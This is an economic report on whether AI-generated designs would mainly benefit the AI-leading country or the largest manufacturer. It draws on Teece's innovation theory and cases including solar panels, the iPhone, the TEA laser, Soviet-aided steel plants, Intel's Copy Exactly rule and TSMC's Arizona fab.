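# Whether AI-Generated Designs Would Flow to the Country with the Most Factories

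## What a design contains and why its portability matters

A design is the information that specifies a product: the drawings or chip layout, the parts list, the materials, the tolerances (how far a dimension may stray from the drawing) and the software built into the product. Engineers keep nearly all of this on computers, so a complete design can cross a border in minutes, while a factory can't. If AI systems come to do much of the world's engineering, one country may have the best designs while another has the most capacity to build them, and it is not obvious which would gain more. The usual example pairs the United States, which leads in AI, with China, the largest manufacturer, but the same argument would apply to any two countries in those positions. In this report, the *leader* is the country whose AI produces the best designs, and the *manufacturer* is the country with the most manufacturing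 capacity.

Suppose an AI in the leader's country designs a warehouse robot that is lighter, stronger and cheaper to run than anything on sale. A few weeks later the manufacturer, whose factories produce about twice as much as the leader's, obtains the files. Its engineers have a three-dimensional model of every part, the wiring diagrams, the list of components to buy and the control software. If the files are enough to make a comparable robot, the manufacturer could in principle build two for every one the leader builds, and the leader has paid for research that mostly benefits its rival. Otherwise, the manufacturer can't yet make the robot, even with a detailed description of it. A *portable design* is one that another producer can turn into a comparable product without further help from the design's owner. Much of the disagreement is about how many AI-generated designs would be portable.

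### Two answers

The argument that designs would flow to the country with the most factories begins with the fact that a good design takes a great deal of research to find but almost none to copy. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, asks whether the country ahead in AI could outgrow all the others combined. The objection it has most trouble answering is *technological diffusion*, the spread of a technology from those who developed it to others by sale, publication, hiring, imitation or theft. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. To prevent a repeat, the leader would have to keep out spies and hackers and also keep every new robot or phone away from anyone who might take it apart, which the essay considers unrealistic. The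 leader's own companies would undermine this effort by competing to sell abroad.

The argument doesn't require theft. Forethought points out that AI labour is worth most in combination with workers, machines and raw materials, and that most of the world's supply of these is outside the United States. American AI systems would therefore instruct people in, say, a German factory on how to build better robots with the machines they already have. So Forethought expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do), even if the American lead is large. Who would collect the profits is a separate question, which depends on who owns the *complementary assets*, the things an inventor needs besides the invention to earn money from it, such as factories, suppliers and distribution.

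The opposing case starts from the fact that a design is made for the machines, suppliers and working habits its designers had in mind, so a producer who lacks them has to replace them. Part of what that producer lacks is *process knowledge*, which means knowing how to make a product reliably and in volume. It includes machine settings, the order of steps, fault-finding and the checking of suppliers. Some of this is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but have not written down, and which they usually pass on by working together.

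A commenter in the forum discussion beneath *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* took this much further. The commenter argued that if superintelligent AI designs the products, human engineers won't understand how some of them work, and others will need manufacturing steps too "finicky and tricky" for anyone else to reproduce. Simple products could be copied, but they would be obsolete by the time the copies appeared. The commenter offered no evidence for this prediction, and it depends heavily on the assumption, which emerged in the replies, that the rival has no AI of similar strength. A capable AI could make it much easier for the rival's engineers to take a robot apart and learn how to copy it. The essay's author expected other countries to have powerful AI too, whether they bought access to it or built their own, and the commenter agreed that this was the crux.

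Factory knowledge protects whichever country has it, and that may well be the manufacturer rather than the leader. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress, argues in *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) that key innovations often happen on the factory floor and that China's hold on components gives it a head start in the next round of products. The commission concedes in the same chapter that product design and the making of niche, high-end components still happen largely in the United States and other advanced economies. So an AI-generated design could be hard to use without process knowledge and still favour the manufacturer, if the leader's own factories lack that knowledge.

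### The layers between an idea and a product in volume

What must a factory have before it can make a hundred thousand knee joints for the imaginary robot?

| Layer | For the knee joint | Digital today? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Torque, speed, weight, working life | Yes, as a written specification |
| Detailed design | Shape and tolerances of each gear, wiring, motor-control software | Yes, almost entirely |
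| Parts and materials | Grade of steel, bearings, magnets, lubricant, approved suppliers | The list is. The suppliers' own methods are usually absent from it |
| Tooling | Moulds, gear-cutting machines, fixtures, test rigs | Drawings and machine programs are. The tools are physical objects |
| Process settings | Cutting speeds, furnace temperatures, order of steps | Partly. Machines store many settings, while operators carry some adjustments in their heads |
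| Test and repair | Pass limits, fault-finding, what to change when joints fail | Partly. Test programs and logs are, much of the diagnosis isn't |

The design itself ends with the parts and materials. *Tooling* means the machines, moulds, masks (the stencils for printing circuits onto chips), fixtures and test equipment needed for production, and a producer must buy or build it however good the files are. Most of the last two rows is process knowledge, which affects the *yield*, the share of units coming off a production line that work. Suppose each joint costs $200 to make, whether or not it works. A working joint then costs about $222 if nine in ten work, and $400 if only half do. Two factories with identical drawings can therefore have very different costs, and the one with the lower yield may be unable to make the product profitably.

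A thief can miss some of a design's digital files. The program that drives a gear-cutting machine may be on a controller in a plant while the drawings are on a server in a design office. The program may also produce poor gears on a different model of machine. Whether the manufacturer in the example has what it needs to build the robot depends a good deal on which computers it got into.

Governments have long known that technology can leak at several of these layers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* recounts that in the late eighteenth century, the British Parliament restricted exports of textile-making tools, the newest equipment and designs for it. Workers with specialised knowledge of the trade could also take it abroad, so Britain forbade them to emigrate. It also kept foreigners out of the early mills.

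### How a design gets from one country to another

A rival can get a design by copying the files, working backwards from a specimen, or buying a licence. Copying files is unlawful when it involves hacking or bribing an employee, but lawful when the owner has published the design for others to use. In the essay series Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that China was probably already stealing Nvidia's chip designs from the Taiwanese supply chain. Stealing files can give the rival the first three layers in full, even before the leader has built a single unit.

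*Reverse engineering* means examining a product to work out how it is built and how to make it. Many legal systems allow this if the buyer obtained the product honestly, though selling a copy may still infringe a patent. Someone who dismantles a prosthetic knee can fairly easily learn its dimensions, alloys and circuit board layout, though the software may be encrypted. A good metallurgist can infer the furnace temperature from traces in the steel, but the order of steps and the tricks that raised the yield are much harder to recover from the finished object.

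Under a licence, the owner sells permission to make the product and normally hands over the files as well. The owner may also choose to include tooling, training and visiting engineers, which can pass on process knowledge that the buyer would not get by stealing the design or dismantling the product.

All of these routes take time. The *copying lag* is the time from when the leader first produces a design to when a rival produces an equivalent in volume. The lag can be short or zero if the rival obtains the files early and already has suitable factories, but it will be long if the rival must wait for a specimen, analyse it and then order new machines.

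### Who has the factories

The standard measure of a country's manufacturing is value added, which is what its factories sell minus the cost of the materials, components and services they buy from others. UNIDO (2024), the United Nations agency for industrial development, put China's share of the world total at 31.8% in 2023, up from 3.0% in 1990. That was about twice the United States' share of 15.0%. Japan had 6.6%, Germany 4.6%, India 3.2% and South Korea 3.0%.

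Other figures make the gap smaller. *US can't overcome manufacturing gap with China* (The Strategist, 2025) cites World Bank data for 2024 that value Chinese manufacturing at $4.7 trillion, about 60% more than the American total of $2.9 trillion. *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026), also using World Bank data, gives China a share of roughly 28%, the United States 17%, the eurozone 15% and Japan 5%. The Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's 2024 share at a similar 27.71%, according to CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster. Most of the disagreement comes from how the sources treat prices. UNIDO values everything in 2015 dollars, which removes the effect of later changes in prices and exchange rates, while the World Bank totals are in 2024 dollars. UNIDO's figure is probably the better guide to how many robots a country could build, because it is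 closer to a count of physical goods.

Neither figure is a good measure of whether a country can make a particular product. Value added combines everything from biscuits to gearboxes; worldwide, food products account for about 10% of it, more than machinery does. A country's abilities can vary widely between products, as a report that The Republic of Agora (2026) republished in January shows. China makes more steel than the rest of the world combined and processes 90% of its rare earths, the metals that go into strong magnets. Despite this capacity, it still had no certified commercial jet engine in flight, though Beijing had made one a priority for years. American companies held 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, though factories in Taiwan make most of those chips.

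Even the Chinese Academy of Engineering distinguishes the size of a country's manufacturing sector from its strength. It scores nine large countries on an index of manufacturing development. For 2024, the United States came first with 191, followed by Germany, China and Japan, each with between 120 and 140 (Li, 2025, *China becomes the world's fourth manufacturing power*). The exact scores depend on how the index's components are weighted, so they shouldn't be relied on too heavily.

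Total output still matters, though, because a country that makes most kinds of products has a good chance of already making something similar to a new one. China was the largest exporter in nearly 60% of product categories in 2024, according to Oxford Economics' *China up the value chain and deeper into export markets* (2026). The USCC calls this shared base of suppliers and skills an "industrial commons". One of its examples is BYD, which made batteries for mobile phones before it made them for cars and became a leading maker of electric vehicles. This breadth should shorten the delay between receiving the design files for a new robot and producing it, but not eliminate it.

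The leader could also use its allies' factories. The OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies that includes the United States, Japan and Germany, still produced 58% of the world's advanced-industry output in 2022, down from 64% in 2012, according to *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington think tank. If those allies build to the leader's designs, the manufacturer's advantage in capacity shrinks or disappears.

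### Why the stakes could be much higher than market share

An *industrial explosion* is a hypothesised period in which AI-directed factories and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating rate. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, sketch three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they guess could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace those workers and build more robots, at first doubling in number perhaps once a year. The last stage is machines on an atomic scale. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar growth rate by a different method, using the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots replaced human labour and output went back into new capacity, the fastest growth consistent with those tables would double physical output roughly every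 year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Growth would start more slowly because autonomous robots and the machine tools to build them are scarce today. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that this shows that an explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since Binder assumes AGI and the robots from the start.

Under growth like that, the copying lag matters as much as the number of factories. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. The manufacturer might start with *R* times the leader's capacity but begin its own explosion *L* years late, because it must first copy the leader's designs. If its capacity stays flat until then, and both double every *T* years once they have started, it ends up with *R* × 2^(−*L*/*T*) times the leader's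 capacity. With twice the leader's capacity at the start and yearly doubling, a one-year lag makes the two equal, and a two-year lag leaves the manufacturer with half as much as the leader. On the World Bank's ratio of about 1.6, a lag of eight months makes them equal.

This calculation is crude because it treats every factory as equally easy to convert to robots, which the jet engine suggests is wrong, and assumes that one successful copy is enough to grow at the leader's pace. But it shows how the country with the weaker AI might end up with more industrial output. With twice the capacity and a six-month lag, the manufacturer would settle at about 1.4 times the leader's output, using designs that the leader had paid to develop. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and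 still win the race to industrial dominance.

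## Who profits when a design is easy to copy

A country that gets a good design and builds it in volume won't necessarily earn much from it. The standard account of who does comes from the Berkeley economist David Teece. In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), he tried to explain why companies that make important inventions often earn so little from them, while imitators and customers do well. He argued that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of certain complementary assets. This is the main economic argument that portable designs favour the manufacturer, because if anyone can have the design, the country with the factories has the part that is hard to get. But Teece attached conditions to his claim, and factories are hard to get less often than one might expect.

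### Teece's conditions

Who profits depends a lot on how well the inventor can protect the invention. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, Teece says that both the law and the nature of the technology can protect it. Patents work fairly well for new chemicals and simple mechanical devices, but competitors can cheaply design around many other patents, and patents on manufacturing processes are especially weak. Secrecy works if a company can sell the product without revealing the secret, as Coca-Cola does with its syrup. Tacit knowledge also protects an inventor, but a portable design has little besides the law to protect it, and a rival government may choose not to enforce it.

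An inventor can sometimes keep control of a design by supplying one component that is hard to copy. Many petrochemical processes, for example, run on a catalyst whose most important properties come from its physical structure, and a customer who analyses the catalyst still won't learn how to make it. The inventor can let others build the whole plant and supply them with the catalyst.

Whether an inventor profits also depends on timing. In a young industry, companies sell very different versions of a product and make them in small numbers on general-purpose equipment. Eventually buyers settle on one type, such as the Model T or the Douglas DC-3 airliner, which Teece calls the dominant design. Companies then compete on price and invest in specialised machinery to cut costs. An inventor may have backed the wrong version by then. De Havilland's Comet jet went into service more than six years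 before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland had committed too much to it to switch to the type that won.

Once the product's design has settled, who profits depends on the kind of assets needed to make and sell it. *Generic* assets suit many products. A factory can make a new running shoe mostly on equipment it already has, though it needs new moulds for the soles. An asset is *specialised* if the product depends on it or it depends on the product, and Teece calls it *cospecialised* if the dependence runs both ways. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, and those shops depended on the engine for work. An inventor can hire generic assets cheaply because many suppliers offer them. Specialised assets are riskier to build, and fewer companies have them. Teece thought the owners of specialised assets could conceivably take all of the profit if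 the invention is also easy to copy.

His main example is the CT scanner, which combines X-ray measurements into cross-sectional images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield invented it at EMI, a British company that also sold records, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than hospitals were used to, so they needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. Two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment, and General Electric was taking orders by 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, the collapse of the scanner business pushed EMI into a takeover.

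The EMI case is imperfect evidence, because in 1977 the US government began to require approval for expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the market just as competitors arrived. It also fits poorly with the idea that whoever has the factories profits, because according to Teece, EMI mainly lacked a service and support network. A country could have the most factories and still lack the asset that matters for a particular product.

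Teece extended the argument to manufacturing and to countries. He pointed out that RCA did most of the work of developing colour television, but American companies made too little money from it because they couldn't match foreign manufacturers' costs. He thought the United States was unlikely to succeed for long in a "designer role" while companies in Japan, Korea, Taiwan or Mexico did the manufacturing. Solar panels and the iPhone are two tests of that prediction, and they gave different results.

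### Solar panels: the manufacturer won the industry but not the profits

Engineers in the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia developed much of the technology in solar panels. Producers based in OECD countries still shipped 80% of the world's finished panels in 2005. By 2023 they shipped less than 10%, and Chinese producers shipped more than 90%, according to the OECD.

Chinese solar companies could acquire the technology without stealing drawings. De la Tour, Glachant and Ménière (2010), in *Innovation and international technology transfer*, interviewed ten of them and found that they had mainly bought the machines on the open market. The price usually included training for the engineers and operators. For the last two steps of production, turning silicon wafers into cells and assembling cells into modules, dozens of suppliers offered complete production lines that a buyer could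 run without much experience. The companies also recruited people who had learned the trade abroad, and 61% of board members at the three largest had studied or worked in other countries.

Green (2016), in *Revisiting the history books*, tells the story of Suntech, the company from which much of the Chinese industry grew. Its founder, Zhengrong Shi, earned his doctorate at the University of New South Wales and brought Australian colleagues with him. One specialist from the university visited several times, for a week or two each, to adjust the first production line and train the engineers. Green works at the same university and has some interest in seeing it get the credit, but his account agrees with the French interviews on the main point, that process knowledge travelled with people.

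Subsidies make it harder to say how much of the shift Teece's theory explains. The OECD found that solar manufacturing was the most heavily subsidised of 15 industries between 2005 and 2024, with subsidies worth about 3.2% of companies' revenue. Green objects that Beijing gave private solar companies no direct support before 2009, and that American investors put $7 billion into the ten largest between 2005 and 2010. Both can be true, since most of the aid came after the take-off. Across all the industries it studied, the OECD estimated that state aid could account for nearly 60% of Chinese companies' gains in global market share, according to Belga, a Belgian news agency. China's commerce ministry called the OECD's report "one-sided and arbitrary", as Alice Li wrote in the *South China Morning Post*.

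The profits went elsewhere. De la Tour and his co-authors also estimated how much of the industry's profit each stage of production earned in 2007:

| Stage | Share of the chain's profit | China's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Purified silicon | 41% | 2.5% |
| Ingots and wafers | 41% | Under 5% |
| Cells and modules | 18% | 27% (35% by another of their figures) |

If Chinese companies earned the average profit at each stage, they made around a third of the panels but took less than a tenth of the total profit. As Teece would have predicted, most of the profit was in silicon and wafers, where a few companies had know-how that others couldn't simply buy.

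China has since taken over those stages as well. It made 93% of the world's purified silicon and 97% of its wafers in 2024, according to *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Even so, its companies are losing money. In 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many modules as were installed, and module prices halved in 2023 and then fell by another quarter. Caixin's *Chart of the Day* (2026) reported that the leading manufacturers may have lost more than 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) combined in 2025, and Yicai's *Chinese Solar Giants Post Combined USD1.5 Billion Loss in First Quarter* reported another 10.5 billion yuan in losses in early 2026. So many companies owned factories that owning one wasn't profitable, and the people who bought the panels probably gained the most.

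### The iPhone: the designer kept the profits

Apple has been very successful in the designer role for most of two decades. *Capturing Value in Global Networks* (Kraemer, Linden and Dedrick, 2011) used the prices of the parts inside an iPhone 4 to work out who earned what. The phone brought in $549, including the carrier's subsidy. Apple kept $321 (58.5%) as gross profit, while workers in China received about $10 (1.8%). The factories were in China, but Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, owned them, and none of the known main suppliers was Chinese.

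The same researchers, Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, had already tested Teece's theory directly on iPods and laptops in *Who Profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains?* (2008). They agreed that his conditions helped to explain who profited. They also concluded that manufacturing had become a commodity in consumer electronics and was no longer a key to profit. This is close to the opposite of what Teece had warned in the 1980s.

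Chinese suppliers then took on more valuable work. Xing (2020), in *How the iPhone Widens the U.S. Trade Deficit with China*, compared the iPhone 3G in 2009 with the iPhone X in 2018. China's contribution to the older phone was $6.50 of assembly work, or 3.6% of the production cost. For the iPhone X it was $104, or 25.4%, including the battery pack, the glass back and the steel frame. The processor, memory and display still came from elsewhere. Xing seems to count the full price of each part from a Chinese company, so the $104 probably includes some imported materials.

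That $104 was only 10.4% of the phone's $1,000 retail price. Apple kept about 59% before marketing and other costs, roughly the share Kraemer and his colleagues had found eight years earlier with a slightly different method. So the Chinese suppliers seem to have gained at the expense of other suppliers rather than Apple. Sony, for example, had made batteries for early iPhones.

Apple paid for a good deal of this learning. The journalist Patrick McGee estimates in his book *Apple in China* that the company has invested $55 billion a year in China since 2015, mainly in machinery and training, according to The Strategist's *Bookshelf*. He also says Apple has trained 28 million workers. An Apple engineer told him, "we've trained a whole country and now that country is using it against us" (WBUR, 2025). By 2020 Chinese companies were making phones that could compete with Apple's, though *A review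 of Apple in China* (Internet Governance Project, 2025) notes that they still relied on American chips and software.

The competition hasn't yet taken Apple's revenue. Apple had 49% of the world's smartphone revenue in the second quarter of 2026 from 21% of the phones shipped, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by 9to5Mac. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) estimated Apple's share of revenue at 53% for the previous quarter.

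Apple kept its profits when the solar pioneers didn't because many of its customers pay extra for things that are much harder to copy than the phone itself. A solar panel is a standard product that people buy largely on price, and a new entrant could buy the machines to make one. Someone who copied every part of an iPhone would still lack Apple's operating system, its apps and its name. In Teece's terms, Apple owned the specialised assets and hired something close to a generic one. The iPhone is therefore a poor example of a portable design making money for its owner.

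### What changes if AI makes designs cheap

Teece assumed that good inventions were rare. AI might change that, so it helps to ask what is scarce. If a robot sells for $20,000 and costs $14,000 in parts, labour and energy, the designer and the factory owner have $6,000 to divide.

| | Plenty of spare factories | Too few factories |
|---|---|---|
| One design far better than the rest | The designer keeps most of the $6,000, much as Apple does | The two have to bargain |
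| Many designs of similar quality | The price falls towards $14,000 and buyers gain, as with solar panels | The factory owner keeps most of the $6,000 |

If AI systems in several countries can all design a decent robot, the industry moves to the bottom row. Factory owners can then make the designers compete on price until a design costs little more than the computing time used to produce it. Even if the leader prevented every leak, its designs could still sell for very little, because the manufacturer's own AI can produce something nearly as good. The leader can charge only for its improvement over the best free alternative. If that improvement makes its robot worth $1,500 more to a customer, a factory will pay at most $1,500 for the design, and only until someone copies it.

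But cheap design also helps the leader in some ways. Teece thought inventors were more likely to arrive at the dominant design when prototypes were cheap, since they could try more versions before committing to one. An AI that can test thousands of robots in simulation should make expensive mistakes like the Comet less likely. Teece also advised companies to aim their research at products that need assets they already own. With human engineers, that restricts what a company can work on, but an AI could redesign a robot around the leader's own machines and suppliers at little extra cost, which would make the design harder to manufacture elsewhere.

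The manufacturer's advantage in the bottom row also depends on factories staying scarce, which they didn't in solar. By Green's figures, China's capacity to make cells grew a hundredfold between 2005 and 2010, from under 300 megawatts a year to over 30 gigawatts, doubling about every nine months. Solar was a small industry that could buy much of its equipment from abroad, so this doesn't show that a whole economy could grow that fast. But it suggests that high profits from a factory can disappear within a few years if other people can order the same machines.

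The leader can also build factories. American capacity for assembling solar modules rose from 14.5 gigawatts in 2023 to more than 50 in early 2025, according to CSIS, although the wafers and cells still came mostly from imports. If AI and robots made most factories quick to build, the number each country has today would matter less. Profits would shift to the producers of whatever was still slow to expand, as they did with purified silicon in 2007. For robots, this might be precision machine tools, magnets, chips or electricity, and the manufacturer already has a strong position in some of these.

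### Earning little and still gaining the ability to produce

Measured by profit, China has done badly out of solar panels and only moderately well out of the iPhone. A government that cares about industrial or military strength would judge both cases differently. In a war, the number of drones a country can build in a month matters far more than what the factory earns on each.

Losses haven't stopped Chinese solar companies from producing. Their exports rose 24.3% in the first half of 2026, to $17.18 billion, even as profitability weakened, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA*. China also has 95% of the world's capacity for making wafers. pv magazine (2026) reports modelling by the International Energy Agency in which factories outside China could in theory have met most of the rest of the world's demand for finished panels in 2024, but without wafers those factories would have little to assemble.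 Beijing wants this kind of dependence. The USCC quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called for tightening other countries' reliance on Chinese production as a deterrent.

Production can also turn an imitator into a designer. China's share of the world's solar patent applications rose from 13% in 2004 to about 65% in 2024, according to CSIS. Patent counts are a rough measure, since many patents are worth little, but a Chinese company, LONGi, also holds the efficiency record for one of the most promising new types of solar cell. If this happened with robots, the leader might lose some of its advantage in design by letting someone else do the manufacturing. That risk would be smaller if the leader's AI kept improving faster than the manufacturer could learn.

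Large manufacturing capacity has drawbacks. The five largest Chinese solar companies cut their workforce by over 30% in 2024, and a government that keeps unprofitable factories open has less to spend on other things. A solar factory also can't easily switch to making missiles. The skills that Apple's suppliers learned, such as shaping metal precisely and making small batteries and cameras, probably carry over better to making robots and drones.

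It also matters who owns a factory and where it is. American shareholders owned a large part of the early Chinese solar industry and could collect its profits, but the plants and trained workers were in China. Teece similarly argued that shareholders of American multinationals may do just as well from a factory abroad, while workers at home lose out. Foreign ownership has been declining in any case. The USCC reports that foreign-owned factories' share of China's exports fell from 46% in 2014 to 27% in 2024.

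In an industrial explosion the difference between profit and capacity would be even larger, because existing capacity builds more capacity. The leader could spend its profits on catching up, but if the manufacturer makes most of the machines a new factory needs, the leader would have to buy them from its rival or first learn to make them.

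## What a factory needs that the design does not contain

Learning to make something from its drawings is straightforward for many products. But people have failed at it with objects far simpler than a robot, sometimes even when the inventors were happy to answer questions. What they lacked, and how long it took them to get it, varied from case to case.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

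In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser. A gas laser gets its energy from an electric discharge through the gas, and at high pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt. The laboratory prevented this by sending very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

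The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned from one that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. Scientists twice tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser.

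Collins described one of the missing details in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser's large capacitor stores charge and releases it through a wire to the top electrode. If the wire is too long, its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) is too high for the laser to work. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect, but not how far apart to put them. People working from the diagram left the heavy capacitor on the bench, while those who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold it up next to the electrode.

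That can be written down in one sentence, but people didn't yet know which details mattered. One scientist told Collins he had four theories of how the laser worked, all contradicting each other. Instructions could also be too demanding. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group that received the equations found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins thought that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

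This evidence applies less well to stolen designs, because a journal article isn't a full design. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that people publish enough to prove they got a result, but never enough for a competitor to repeat it. A later article did include scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins published before he knew whether this attempt worked. A full set of files for a robot would show where the capacitor goes, but it might still omit things the designers hadn't noticed.

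Skilled groups could also catch up fairly quickly. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version of the laser. Other cases took much longer. Around 1980, physicists in Russia measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. Western laboratories tried for some years to repeat the measurements and succeeded only in 1999, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), which attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

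### Soviet machines, with and without Soviet training

Collins couldn't measure how much a factory loses when it lacks this knowledge. The best estimate comes from a programme in 1950s China, in which the Soviet Union agreed to help build copies of its own plants. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed 304 steel plants from the programme for four decades.

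Each plant was supposed to get modern Soviet machinery with its blueprints, and about three years of training from Soviet experts. Almost everything arrived late. Soviet factories fell behind on the orders, the experts first had to learn to run the newest machines, and their translators took longer than planned to learn Chinese. Then the two governments quarreled, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then, 98 plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and still ran on old Chinese equipment.

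Which plants missed out was largely an accident, so the programme works almost like an experiment. Planners wanted plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan to copy the same steelworks in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan, and the Soviet trainers reached Baotou but had to go home before reaching Tangshan. A foreign visitor in the early 1960s found Baotou making high-quality steel with systematic checks. At Tangshan, which had the same modern furnaces, workers copied Soviet products without thinking and scrapped enormous amounts. Taiyuan looked new from a distance, but its equipment resembled that of a 1930s factory. Giorcelli and Li checked that the three groups of plants had similar output, productivity and workforces before the transfers.

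Soviet machinery without training made no clear difference to a plant's output for the first two years. After seven years, output had risen to 12% above that of plants that received neither machinery nor training, but the advantage then shrank until it was undetectable after 20 years. Plants that received both produced 7.9% more than those with machinery alone after two years, 19.1% more after 20 and 48.7% more after 40, using similar numbers of workers and similar amounts of coke and iron.

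As part of the training, Soviet experts showed the Chinese how to sample molten metal so that checking its composition took two minutes instead of 50, which let workers correct a batch while they were still making it. They also taught workers to service machines before they broke down. The gap between the trained plants and those that received only machinery was widest decades later, when the Soviet machines were long out of date. The trained plants had opened research laboratories and training schools, and they developed or adopted newer ways of making steel. The plants with only machinery were no more likely to do so than plants that had received nothing.

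So a manufacturer with the machines and blueprints but no training could still produce. Output gaps of this size wouldn't matter much to a country with twice the leader's capacity. But they understate the problem, because the untrained plants also scrapped more of their steel. These plants did not acquire the ability to improve, even after decades of running the machines. Chinese solar companies did go from producing other people's technology to developing their own, but they had hired people with foreign training from the start.

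The comparison probably overstates what a modern manufacturer would lose. In 1957 fewer than 35% of technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school. The Soviet courses taught mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as how to run particular machines, and some of that material was in textbooks. The Soviet experts also took their papers home in 1960, so the untrained plants may have lacked documents as well as experience. China now has plenty of engineers. On the other hand, steel was an established product, and a plant could find out quickly whether a batch was good. A lack of training could matter more for a product that takes months to test or that nobody has made before.

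### Intel's rule of copying everything

Intel found that it could lose know-how even when it moved a process between its own factories. It developed the process for each generation of chips on one production line and then transferred it to others. Engineers at the new sites used the move to make improvements, such as buying a newer model of machine or altering a setting. When Intel did this with chips whose smallest features were about a thousandth of a millimetre across, yields at its second and third factories fell below those at the first and took several months to catch up. With the next generation, the new sites needed about a year to reach equal yields, and a reliability problem delayed one factory by three months.

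In the 1990s Intel switched to a rule it called Copy Exactly. A new factory had to duplicate everything that might affect the process, including the diameter of each pipe and the number of bends in it. It could depart from the original only if copying was physically impossible or the benefit of a change was overwhelming. Engineers then compared the new line with the old one at four levels:

1. the gas flows, temperatures, pressures and other inputs to each machine
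2. the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film
3. small test circuits
4. the finished chips

If a comparison failed, they had to find the cause. Intel did not let them correct the result by adjusting another setting, because that might disrupt something nobody was measuring.

The rule was unpopular. In a talk published by Stanford's technology ventures programme (STVP, 2024), an Intel executive recalled announcing it to 21 colleagues, who asked whether they would get to vote. He said they would, but that he had 22 votes. Intel's factories ended up with the same paint and tiles.

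When Intel built new chip factories, it copied everything from the original line, even the paint, because that was easier than working out which details mattered. Paint is unlikely to affect a chip, but air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water both did, and the length of a cooling hose once had catastrophic effects. Copying everything also made mistakes easier to trace. When the metal lines on some chips came out faulty, engineers had so few differences to check that within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in a machine's settings. By Intel's own account, new factories matched the yields of the original line from the first wafers, the discs of silicon that become chips.

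With this method, a company can pass on process knowledge that it doesn't fully understand. But the new factory needs the same machines from the same suppliers and a working line to compare itself with. A thief who copied Intel's settings would have no such line, and might not have the machines. Lack of machines is a particular problem for the most advanced chips, because export controls stop China from buying the best lithography machines, which print the circuits, so a Chinese factory has to use other machines and find its own settings for them.

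### TSMC's move to Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple, Nvidia and many others, has used a similar method to take its processes to Arizona. One of its executives told an audience that "everything is actually a copy from Taiwan" (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC Offers a Peek at 'Global Gigafab' Process Replication Program*).

TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, described an earlier attempt as a dream that became a nightmare. In 1996 TSMC decided to set up a factory in Washington state with three of its customers, expecting costs close to Taiwan's. According to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), the company needed four years to get the factory running normally, and profit margins stayed 20–25% lower than in Taiwan on identical products.

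TSMC relied heavily on moving people between Taiwan and its Arizona site. From April 2021, hundreds of newly hired American engineers went to Tainan, Taiwan, for 12 to 18 months of training, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). TSMC also brought in around 500 Taiwanese workers to speed up construction, and at the end of 2024 about half of the site's roughly 2,200 employees were from Taiwan, as 9to5Mac reported. Rest of World reporters interviewed more than 20 current and former employees and found that the company was struggling to reconcile American and Taiwanese ways of working.

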